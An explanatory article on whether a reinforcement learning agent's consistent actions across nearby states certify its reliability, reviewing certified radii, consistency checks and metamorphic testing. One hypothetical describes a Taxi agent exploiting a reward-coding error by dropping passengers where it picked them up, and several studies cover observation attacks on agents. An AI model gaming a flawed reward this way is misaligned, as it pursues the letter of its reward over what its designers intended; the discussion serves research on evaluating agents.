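# Can behavioral consistency across nearby states certify that a reinforcement learning agent is reliable?

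## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its behavior toward whatever earned more. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Most modern policies are neural networks, and nobody can simply read the rule from the network, so researchers test how the agent behaves. One such test changes the agent's situation slightly and checks whether the chosen action changes too. The question is whether an action that stays the same through many small changes is really more trustworthy than one that flips at the first.

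Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a standard practice task, is small enough to work through by hand. A taxi drives on a five-by-five grid with a few internal walls, and has to collect a passenger from one of four marked squares (Red, Green, Yellow and Blue) and deliver them to another. Suppose the taxi and the passenger are both on Red and the destination is Yellow. A well-trained taxi picks the passenger up. It does the same if the destination is Blue, but if the taxi is one square to the east, it drives instead.

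The observer now knows that the choice depends on the taxi's location and, at this point, not on the passenger's destination. Both are correct, but the observer needs the rules of the task to know that. Seeing whether the action changes between states gives information about the policy, but not about which action is right. For this same state, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) reports that an untrained network drove north into the wall and kept doing so across nine connected states, while the trained network's correct pickup held across only three.

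### States, values and gaps

A state is everything about the situation that the agent's choice may depend on. In Taxi, it consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (on one of the four marked squares or in the taxi) and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. A neighborhood is the set of states close to a given state under a stated measure of distance or similarity. Decision stability is the degree to which the policy chooses the same action throughout a neighborhood.

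To call an action right or wrong, one needs a measure of how good it is. Taxi charges 1 point per step, pays 20 for a delivery and charges 10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off. The action value, written Q, is the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. Here are the values on Red, with the passenger there and Yellow four squares to the south, if the taxi plays perfectly after its first action and later rewards count as much as early ones:

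| First action | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Pick up | 15 |
| North or west, into a wall | 14 |
| South or east, then back | 13 |
| Drop off (illegal) | 5 |

The optimal action is the one with the highest value under perfect play, here the pickup. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, here a single point, so hitting the wall once does little harm. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticizes the measure because it counts the loss from only one departure from the optimal action, and a policy can repeat its departure forever. The taxi that drives north from Red hits the wall and stays on Red, where the same policy sends it north again. Taxi cuts an episode off after 200 steps, by which time the taxi has lost 200 points.

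Gaps still matter for interpreting stability. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that a large gap makes a wrong choice more harmful but less likely, because the two actions are easier to tell apart. The reverse is true of a small gap. The gap can also be zero. With the passenger on Green and the taxi one square away diagonally, north and east are equally good. A policy that switches between them is unstable but never wrong, so instability doesn't prove error either. A learned policy adds a further complication because it relies on estimates of the action values, which may be wrong.

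### Acting and abstaining

An agent can use a stability score to act only when its decision is stable. Otherwise it abstains, passing the decision to a person, another system or a safe default. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines two quantities for evaluating such a system. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which for right-or-wrong decisions is the error rate.

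Suppose an agent faces ten decisions and would get three wrong. Acting on all ten gives 100% coverage and a 30% error rate. If it acts only on the six most stable decisions and gets one wrong, coverage falls to 60% and selective risk, the error rate among the decisions it acts on, falls to one in six, or about 17%. The four abstentions prevent two errors but also give up two correct decisions.

Tightening the rule further helps only to the extent that stability ranks errors below correct decisions. Suppose the remaining error is among the two most stable decisions. An agent that acts on those two alone has a coverage of 20% and a selective risk of 50%, which is worse than if it had never abstained. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a more selective system *can* achieve lower risk, but answers fewer queries.

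How much harm an abstention does depends on who or what makes the decision instead. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes two ways to score abstentions. One penalizes the agent for abstaining, and the other scores the whole system on what the person or backup model eventually achieves. If abstentions weren't scored in some way, an agent that never acts would appear to make no mistakes.

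### Reliable in what sense

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability as engineers do, as a system performing its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. On their account, a reliability claim is meaningless without a definition of failure. People use at least three such definitions when they call a reinforcement learning agent reliable.

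In the narrowest sense, an agent is reliable if its action is the best one available in a given state. A broader sense concerns whether it completes its task, and an agent can meet either standard without meeting the other. A taxi that takes a pointless detour has chosen a suboptimal action but still delivers its passenger. In a task that involves chance, an agent can choose the best action every time and still fail. A neighborhood probe, which checks whether the agent behaves consistently in nearby states, examines single decisions, so even a perfect result for one decision would not show whether the agent will complete the task.

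A further question is whether the agent pursues what its designers intended. Suppose a coding error meant that Taxi gave its 20 points for a drop-off on *any* marked square. The best policy would then be to pick the passenger up on Red and set them down again on Red, which earns 19 points, while delivering them to Yellow as intended earns 15. Every action would be optimal and every episode a success under the reward the agent was trained on. The behavior would also be stable, since changing the destination would not affect it. Comparing the agent only with itself would therefore never reveal the error.

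Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer the most developed attempt to measure reliability separately from success. They study agents built on language models, which carry out tasks such as web research and customer service by calling software tools. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics between them:

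- Consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness: whether performance holds up under tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks its operating rules, and how much harm follows when it does.

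The metric for outcome consistency does not measure correctness, since it gives an agent that always fails a task the same score as one that always solves it. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². With five attempts, zero or five successes score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues intentionally separate reliability from accuracy, and they have a decent reason. Operators can identify and avoid a fixed set of tasks that an agent fails, but they can't do this for an equally accurate agent that fails at random. Their results also suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability rose only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

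A neighborhood probe fits only loosely under their robustness heading. Their robustness metrics compare success rates before and after a disturbance, so an agent that solves 10% of its tasks either way scores a perfect 1. The disturbances also change only things that should not matter, such as the order of fields in a database reply. A probe over nearby states mixes harmless changes with ones that should alter the decision, such as moving a taxi off the passenger's square, so someone has to know which changes are harmless.

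Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment outside their scope and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its users never wanted.

### How strong a claim

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds, given stated assumptions, so encouraging evidence is not enough. El-Yaniv and Wiener give one that derives correctness from agreement. Their method starts with a finite list of candidate rules for labeling cases and deletes every rule that mislabels a training example. It answers a new case only if all the surviving rules agree, and otherwise abstains. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule was on the list, the true rule survives, so any unanimous answer matches its answer and must be correct.

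This is about agreement between rules rather than between states, but it shows what such a proof has to look like. The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the true rule is among those being compared. Without that assumption, the remaining rules can all agree and still be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that, for some infinite families of rules, no method that guarantees zero error can also guarantee that it will ever give an answer.

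A statistical guarantee is weaker but requires less. Simeone distinguishes a guarantee that holds for each observation from a weaker one that holds on average over observations. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrate a system on cases with known answers, can provide the average kind from data alone, without a model of the environment. However, an agent can meet an average error limit of 5% by being always right in 95% of the situations it meets and always wrong in the rest. This limits the guarantee's usefulness to an operator who cares about one particular decision.

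An observed correlation between consistency and correctness is the weakest kind of support, and much of the evidence about language-model agents is of this kind. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models. Agents that took at most two distinct sequences of actions across their attempts at a task were right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% for those that took four or more. But easy tasks tend to produce both consistent behavior and correct answers, and the paper identifies difficulty as the main confounder. On the hard tasks, the pattern reversed, and 52 of the 61 consistent task-model pairings counted as wrong. A stable but incorrect decision is called consistent-wrong.

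Correlations also vary with the setting. *GraphACM* (2026) reports a rank correlation between action consistency and success of 0.80–0.83 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only 0.25–0.40 on WebShop, a simulated online store. The agents' actions were highly consistent on some WebShop tasks that they never solved. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) tested whether its measure of behavioral stability predicted correctness and found that it did not. The measure failed to separate 21 questions to which an agent mostly gave the same wrong answer from 62 that it mostly got right.

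### Consistent with what

Most of these studies compare an agent's behavior across repeated runs, while the neighborhood probe compares it across nearby states. "Consistency" can refer to at least four different properties.

- Consistency across nearby states compares a policy's action in one state with its actions in slightly different states. These are hypothetical variations, and the agent may never visit them.
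- Consistency across repeated runs starts the same task again from the same state. Any difference comes from randomness in the agent or its surroundings.
- Consistency across successive moments looks within a single run. Some robot policies plan several movements ahead and replan before they finish, so *ActProbe* (2026) compares the overlapping parts of consecutive plans. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does much the same but smooths the score over time, because robots also replan during successful runs and only persistent replanning points to failure.
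- Consistency across separate training runs compares policies that the same algorithm produced from different random starts. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train such policies to behave alike, while noting that an algorithm which always output one constant policy would meet the requirement trivially.

Evidence about one kind of consistency does not automatically carry over to another. In Taxi, for example, moves involve no randomness, so a taxi with a fixed policy and a fixed starting state repeats itself exactly in every run, even if its action changes with every neighboring square or it is driving into a wall. Its consistency across runs therefore doesn't show whether it behaves consistently across nearby states.

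Measurements also show that an algorithm with one kind of reliability may lack another. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tracked how much performance varied during training, between training runs, and between repeated trials of a finished policy. Two algorithms for simulated robot control, SAC and TD3, had the best median performance during training, but their finished policies were comparatively erratic from one trial to the next.

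Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, found a similar split in some 9,000 records of software-engineering agents. On their similarity scale, where 1 means identical behavior, an agent built on the largest Llama model scored 0.35 between attempts at the same task and 0.07 across different tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both. The absolute numbers call for some caution because the gap between the two systems depends heavily on how the metric represents behavior, and because the Llama agents all ran on the same supporting software. The narrower finding, that an agent can behave similarly across attempts at one task without using a common approach across tasks, rests on three systems with large samples.

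An agent that always succeeds must have consistent outcomes across repeated runs, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, so inconsistent outcomes at least show that an agent sometimes fails. But even an agent that always succeeds may need to act differently in nearby states. A perfect taxi has to change its action when it moves off the passenger's square, and a taxi that tried to pick up passengers everywhere would be more stable than the perfect one.

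## How the stability of a decision is measured

To measure how stable a decision is, a tester first has to say which other states count as close to it. Researchers use three main kinds of neighborhood:

- A ball around the observation. The observation is the list of numbers that the agent receives, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and the ball contains every list within some distance of it. This suits an agent whose camera or sensors may be slightly off.
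- A graph of states. The tester describes each state by a few factors, such as the taxi's square and the passenger's location, and links any two states that differ by one small change.
- States that a rule of the task makes equivalent. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board gives a position that looks quite different but is worth exactly the same to both players.

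The choice of neighborhood can determine the result. For example, the perfect taxi's pickup on Red is 100% stable if the neighborhood consists of the states with a different destination, Green or Blue, because the taxi picks up in all of them. The same correct pickup is 0% stable if the neighborhood consists of the states with the taxi one square away, because the taxi drives in all of those.

The choice also affects what a tester can conclude from whether the action flips. If the same action is right throughout the neighborhood, a flip means the policy has made a mistake, unless the actions are equally good. But a policy that never flips must be wrong somewhere if the right action varies.

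### Searching outward from a state

STACHE, which Elashkin and Grumberg released in December 2025, works on a graph of states. The user chooses the factors and labels each one as numerical (such as a coordinate) or categorical (such as a color). The distance between two states is then

*d* = (sum of the differences in the numerical factors) + (number of categorical factors that differ).

Moving the taxi two squares and changing the destination therefore gives a distance of 3. Walls don't affect this distance, so two squares separated by a wall are neighbors even though the taxi can't drive directly between them.

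The measured stability can also depend on whether the user labels a feature as categorical or numerical. Taxi numbers its marked squares from 0 to 3, with Green as 1, Yellow as 2 and Blue as 3. Suppose a taxi with a passenger on board drives east when its destination is Green or Blue, and west when it is Yellow. If the user labels the destination as categorical, the Green and Blue states are direct neighbors. If the user labels it as numerical, they are two units apart with Yellow between them, and the search may never connect them.

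From a starting state, the algorithm runs a breadth-first search, which explores outward one unit at a time:

1. Record the policy's action in the starting state and put that state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the policy for its action there.
3. If the action is the same, add the state to the region and put its unseen neighbors in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as part of the boundary and don't search beyond it.
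5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The search produces what Elashkin and Grumberg call a robustness region, a connected set of states in which the action stays the same. The boundary states closest to the start are the minimal counterfactuals, which show the smallest changes that flip the decision. The search can't miss them, because every state closer to the start than the nearest flip shares the original action. The method is exact and doesn't require access to the network's internals.

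A perfect taxi picks up passengers on all four marked squares, but because a region must be connected, these pickups form four separate regions, one for each square. Getting from a pickup on Red to a pickup on Green one change at a time requires moving either the taxi or the passenger first, and in the states between them there is no passenger on the taxi's square to pick up.

Elashkin and Grumberg compared networks from different stages of training in two Taxi states. One is the pickup on Red. In the other, the taxi is in the upper left of the grid and the passenger is on Yellow, to the south.

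| Situation | Training | Action | Size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger on the taxi's square | None | North, into the wall (wrong) | 9 |
| Passenger on the taxi's square | Half | Pickup (correct) | 3 |
| Passenger on the taxi's square | Full | Pickup (correct) | 3 |
| Passenger on Yellow | Half | North (wrong) | 1 |
| Passenger on Yellow | Full | South (correct) | 125 |

Nine states lie one unit from the starting state: two with the taxi on another square, four with the passenger elsewhere and three with another destination. The trained network picks up the passenger in only two of them. Those two and the starting state, where it also picks up, differ only in the destination. The network could hardly pick up in more of the nine, since a pickup is legal only when the taxi is on the passenger's square.

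The move south holds across 125 states, a quarter of the total, partly because many different trips from the upper left of the grid can start with the same action. A wall blocks the direct way east from there, so the best routes to Green and Blue can also start with a move south.

So region size has no fixed relation to correctness. Any minimum size low enough to accept the correct pickup, whose region has 3 states, would also accept the untrained network's drive into the wall, whose region has 9.

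Elashkin and Grumberg see a pattern in which training shrinks the regions of actions that need precision and expands those of general navigation. That seems right for these two states, but a tester must already know which kind of action the situation calls for to use it. Five measurements are also too few to show how often region size would mislead a tester in practice.

A tester learns more from the minimal counterfactuals than from the size. Single changes led the untrained network to make arbitrary moves east or west. When the taxi or the passenger was moved away, the trained networks switched from pickup to driving, as the rules of the task require.

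In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in an empty room in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one state the agent moved forward, and it chose the same action across a region of 16 states that formed a corridor. In another it also moved forward, but the region had only 2 states, and shifting the agent up by one cell made it turn instead. Elashkin and Grumberg call this second decision brittle and interpret it as a lack of confidence. However, their maps show the agent at that location facing down and facing right, and the goal was below it and to the right. A step forward in either direction would have brought the agent closer to the goal, so there is no sign that the decision was wrong.

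The search visits the whole region, so it takes more computation as the region grows. For large problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shortened version that stops once it has found the nearest states where the decision flips, which gives the distance to the boundary but not the full extent of the region. The method also depends on factors that a person can interpret, unlike raw pixels.

### Certifying a radius

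An agent that sees the world through a camera has far too many possible observations to list. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for proving that the agent's action stays the same for every observation within a certain distance of a given one. The method adapts randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification that averages a network's output over many noisy copies of its input. It assumes that an attacker changes what the agent observes, but not the world itself.

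For a single decision, the method works as follows:

1. Make *m* copies of the observation and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in each copy.
2. Run the agent's network on each copy to get an estimated value for every action. Clip the estimates to a fixed range, from *V*min to *V*max, and average them for each action.
3. Choose the action with the highest average, *Q*₁. Call the runner-up's average *Q*₂.
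4. Allow for sampling error. With a chance of error of at most α for each bound, the true average lies no more than Δ = (*V*max − *V*min) × √(ln(1/α) / 2*m*) away on the unfavorable side. Lower *Q*₁ by Δ and raise *Q*₂ by Δ. If the first action is no longer ahead, there is no certificate.
5. Otherwise, express both adjusted values as fractions of the range, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and compute the radius:

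*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It turns a fraction into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1.

The proof uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change per unit of distance. Wu and colleagues show that averaging over noise gives each action's score, σΦ⁻¹(*p*), a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the observation moves by a distance *r*, the leading action's score can fall by at most *r* and the runner-up's can rise by at most *r*. The runner-up therefore can't overtake until the observation has moved by half the gap between their scores. This smoothness is a property of the agent's averaged estimates and doesn't imply that the task itself is smooth.

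Suppose the values range from 0 to 10, the noise level σ is 0.1, α is 5%, and the two best actions average 8 and 5. The radius then depends on how many noisy copies the agent uses:

| Noisy copies | Allowance Δ | Adjusted values | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.0 | 7.0 and 6.0 | 0.014 |
| 15,000 | 0.1 | 7.9 and 5.1 | 0.039 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.0 and 5.0 | 0.042 |

If the runner-up averaged 6.5, then 150 copies would give adjusted values of 7.0 and 7.5, and no certificate.

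These radii are small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a radius of 0.039 allows one number to change by 0.039 or many numbers to change by much less. If the change is spread evenly over an image of 84 × 84 pixels, each pixel can change by less than 0.0005. More noise raises σ in the formula, but it also blurs the estimates and tends to bring the two averages closer together, so past some point it stops increasing the radius.

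The calculation does not use the true value of any action. If the action the network values at 8 were really the worst one available, the radius would be the same. The certificate establishes only that the action stays constant. It covers the smoothed policy, which averages over noisy copies of the observation before acting, but not the original network run once on the plain observation. Smoothed image classifiers can abstain when the evidence is too weak, but Wu and colleagues' agent takes its highest-scoring action whether or not it has a certificate.

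They used the method to compare nine ways of training an agent, mainly on the Atari games Freeway and Pong. On Freeway, RadialRL, which trains against worst-case disturbances, had the largest radii at every noise level. Standard training had much smaller radii, which barely grew with more noise. On Pong, a version of SA-MDP, which penalizes an agent for changing its action when its observation changes slightly, did best. The radii on Pong also rose and fell regularly as the ball moved back and forth, so the same policy was much more stable at some moments than at others.

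Wu and colleagues also put a lower bound on total reward, which is closer to what an operator cares about. In a game without randomness, their search follows every sequence of actions that disturbances of a given size could cause and takes the lowest score among them. Real attacks never pushed scores below the bounds. But if the disturbance is smaller than the radius at every step, no action changes and the agent gets the same score it would get undisturbed, even if that score is low.

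### Newer certificates

Later work has mostly tried to get larger guarantees, often for total reward. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train the agent to enlarge its certified radius directly, whereas earlier methods only added noise during training. They certify up to twice the expected reward of previous methods. They also report that, with smoothing, the guaranteed reward drops rapidly to zero as the radius grows and is well below what the same agent gets without noise.

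*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends the reward bounds to agents that avoid risk. Training an agent to be cautious generally improved its guarantee, especially against stronger disturbances, but too much caution weakened the guarantee.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a bad policy can have a large certified radius. Four simulated robots shared an 8 × 8 grid, and each had to reach its own goal while seeing only the cells around it. Ahmed trained the robots in five ways and measured their success with clean observations, their success under the most damaging of 21 attack settings, and their average certified radius.

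| Training | Success, clean | Success, worst attack | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Against attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Against attacks, then further training that rewards a larger radius | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Standard, then copied into a smoother policy | 59.2% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Against attacks, then copied into a smoother policy | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

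The two policies with the largest radii performed worst at the task in clean conditions, and the one with the largest radius almost never succeeded under the worst attack. Ahmed explains that these policies learned to be smooth on another policy's routes, but when they acted on their own, they reached states that this training had never covered.

Among the other three policies, those with a larger radius did better under attack, so the radius is somewhat informative. But an operator who chose among all five by radius alone would have picked a policy that fails more than 40% of the time even without an attack.

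Ahmed reports success rates for the plain network, but the certified radii apply to a smoothed wrapper around it. Running the wrapper cut clean success to about 65% for all the policies, so Ahmed uses the radius to compare training methods and makes no guarantee about the deployed robots.

### Checks that follow from the rules

A tester who doesn't know the right answer in any single state may still know how the right answers in several states must be related. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test. The tester finds a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers such that whenever the inputs satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q. If a system's answers to such inputs violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

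Fluri and colleagues' main example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win). People can't check most of these scores, but the rules of chess imply that some pairs of positions must have the same value. The researchers tested four kinds of pair. The percentages show how often the two scores differed by more than the stated amount, after allowing for whose turn it was.

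| Change to the position | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's setups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

For the rotated and reflected boards, 0.6% is about 1,200 positions. Both boards in a pair have the same true value, so if their scores differ by more than 0.25, at least one score is off by more than 0.125. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

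The percentages don't measure how often the engine errs in normal play. Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated theirs at random, with four non-pawn pieces on each side. The checks also compare scores, and a score can shift without changing the engine's choice of move. An engine could also misjudge both boards of a pair by the same amount, and the check would find no difference.

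Leela looks ahead before it scores a position, and the results above used 400 search nodes, roughly the number of positions it examines. More search made it more consistent. On the recommended-move check, the share of differences above 0.25 fell from 11.2% with one node to 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200. More search also makes the engine stronger, so consistency and strength rose together here. But the improvement was slow, since eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

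Chess engines of similar strength can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues gave Stockfish, another top engine, enough search to match Leela's playing strength. They then swapped the two sides' setups and compared each engine's scores before and after. The scores differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for Stockfish and 0.01% for Leela. The exact ratio means little because Stockfish assigns extreme scores more readily, which inflates its differences.

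The measured failure rate also depends on how the tester looks for inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random boards, keeps those with the largest inconsistencies, and mixes and alters them to produce the next generation. With 1,600 search nodes, random sampling found differences above 0.25 on 0.4% of boards, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them on 0.9–1.2%. For differences above 0.75, the share rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2%. A low failure rate on random samples is therefore weak evidence of how bad the worst cases are or how easily an adversary could find them.

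A single violation in these tests proves that a system has at least one error, but no number of passes can prove that it has none. For example, an engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. For many properties, proving that a system is consistent on all inputs is computationally intractable, and even that proof would not show that the system is correct.

Passing one check doesn't imply passing another. In a separate experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, to forecast future events. Its probabilities for an event and for the opposite event strongly contradicted each other in 10.9% of cases. Prompting it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but strong disagreements between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rewording test had only 104 questions, so that rise may be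 due to chance, but the improvement didn't carry over to reworded questions.

### Testing policies on related states

Software engineers had used the same idea for decades under the name metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output must change when its input changes in a certain way. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials, whose output for *n* + 1 must be (*n* + 1) times its output for *n*. The paper adapts such relations to the states and actions of a reinforcement learning agent, without assuming that any particular action is correct.

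*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for running these and other tests on policies. In one example, an agent landing a spaceship should use more thrust when the tester increases gravity, so unchanged behavior reveals a fault. A similar relation for Taxi would require pickup attempts to stop when the taxi leaves the passenger's square, which would catch a taxi that attempts pickups everywhere. Gross and colleagues note that such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

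A policy's failures are harder to interpret than a program's, because some failures are unavoidable. If a simulated car starts a meter behind a stopped truck at full speed, it will crash under any policy. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by comparing a state with an easier version of it. On a simulated highway, removing some of the traffic makes the task easier, since a driver could make the same moves and still avoid a crash. If the policy succeeds in the original traffic but crashes after some cars are removed, that crash was avoidable.

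The proof takes one line. Let *s* be the harder state and *t* the easier one. Write *F* for the policy's probability of failure and *F*\* for the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the policy does worse on the easier state, then

*F*(*t*) > *F*(*s*) ≥ *F*\*(*s*) ≥ *F*\*(*t*).

The first step is what the tester observed. The second holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the third because *t* is easier. So *F*(*t*) is greater than *F*\*(*t*), and the tester can conclude that a better policy exists for *t* without knowing what it is.

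Eniser and colleagues built this into a tool called π-fuzz. It takes random actions to reach varied states, then slightly changes the obstacles in each one. The changes have to be small because a good policy rarely fails on a much easier state. In three simple games, the tool found thousands of distinct bugs in well-trained policies.

Estimating a failure probability takes many runs, so to save time the tool often fixes the random events in advance and compares one run from each state. A policy can fail this comparison by taking a sensible risk that happened to go badly, but Eniser and colleagues report that most of the states they flagged this way contained real bugs.

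This method evaluates whole runs, so it comes closer than a probe of single actions to measuring whether an agent completes its task. But it detects only differences in success, so a policy that crashes in both heavy and light traffic passes the comparison.

In the highway example, a person had to decide which changes make the task easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) automates this step for classical planning, where the rules are fully known and actions have no random effects. There, a bug is any state from which the policy's plan is worse than the best one. Checking this directly is as hard as solving the planning problem, so the method compares the state with related states instead. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann continue this line of work in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* and describe such tests as sufficient criteria for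 identifying bugs, so a state that passes may still be a bug.

*MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine general relations for agents in tasks where small changes to a state have only limited effects on what happens next and on the reward. Each relation needs a threshold for how much two runs may differ before the test reports a fault. Li and colleagues damage copies of a trained agent in various ways, then tune the thresholds so that the original always passes and as many damaged copies as possible fail. With 80 damaged agents across three standard control tasks, the relations had average detection rates of 73%, 93% and 87%.

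Those rates measure how well the tests distinguish a damaged agent from the original. Li and colleagues state that they assume the original is correct when tuning the thresholds, and they recommend those thresholds only for checking later versions of the same agent. Any flaw in the original therefore counts as acceptable behavior, and a later version that fixes it could fail the test.

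## When a stable decision has to be correct

A stability measurement depends only on the policy, so proving that a stable decision is correct also requires facts about the task. The most useful fact is that nearby states often have similar action values. Where they do, an action that is best by a wide margin in one state can't be a bad choice in states close to it.

### The influence radius

Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let *L* be a Lipschitz constant for the action values, and let Δ be the action gap in some state *s*, the best action's lead over the second-best. Moving a distance *r* away from *s* can lower the best action's value by at most *Lr* and raise any other action's value by at most *Lr*. The lead is then still at least Δ − 2*Lr*, so the same action stays best as long as

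*r* < Δ / (2*L*).

Rachelson and Lagoudakis call this limit the influence radius. It is calculated from true values, so the right choice stays the same within it. The similar certified radius of Wu and colleagues is based on the network's own estimates and guarantees only that the network's choice stays the same.

Nobody can usually read *L* off a task directly, so the theorem builds it from simpler constants:

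- *Lr* limits how fast the reward changes. The same action in two states a distance *d* apart earns rewards that differ by at most *Lr* × *d*.
- *Lp* limits how fast the consequences change. The same action in those two states leads to next states at most *Lp* × *d* apart. If the outcome is random, this is a distance between two probability distributions, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.
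- *Lπ* limits how fast the policy's action changes from state to state.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

Together they give

*L* = *Lr* / (1 − γ*Lp*(1 + *Lπ*)).

The formula for *L* comes from extending the task one step at a time. In a one-step task, action values differ only through the reward, so *L* equals *Lr*. Each further step multiplies the previous value of *L* by γ*Lp*(1 + *Lπ*) and adds *Lr*. With *Lr* = 1, γ = 0.9, *Lp* = 0.5 and *Lπ* = 0, the multiplier is 0.45, so *L* rises from 1 to 1.45, 1.65 and 1.74, approaching 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.82. An action gap of 0.4 then gives a radius of 0.4 / (2 × 1.82), or about 0.11.

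With *Lp* = 1.2, the multiplier is 1.08. The running sums are 1, 2.08, 3.25 and so on, growing without limit, so the theorem gives no bound and no radius. It applies only when γ*Lp*(1 + *Lπ*) is below 1. When this condition fails, the argument can't rule out abrupt changes in the values, but Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that the failure doesn't prove such changes occur.

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) notes that the condition is unnecessary when episodes end after a limited time, because the sum then has a finite number of terms. But the result may be of little use, because *L* can grow quickly with the number of steps. With a multiplier of 1.08, *L* is about 14.5 after ten steps, which shrinks the radius to 0.014, and about 60 million after 200 steps.

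The condition fails in some ordinary tasks. Rachelson and Lagoudakis tested their method on a pendulum that a moving cart has to keep upright. Under their equations of motion, a small difference in tilt near the top grows by a factor of about 1.5 in each control interval of a tenth of a second. The condition would therefore require γ to be below about 0.66, which would make the agent ignore almost everything beyond the next second. In the experiment, they assumed a cautious, fixed ratio of radius to gap instead of using the formula. They also suggest testing such an assumption by sampling extra states inside the supposed radius and shrinking the ratio whenever the predicted action isn't the best.

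For one family of tasks, a bound exists whatever the value of *Lp*. *Finite Reliability Representations* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studies agents that can't see the true state and instead hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The value of an action under a belief is an average over the possible states, so it can't change faster than the largest possible total reward allows. If rewards never exceed *R* in size, *L* = *R* / (1 − γ), with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9, *L* is 10, and a gap of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.02, which is enough to move one percentage point of probability from one state to another.

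### Policies that jump between actions

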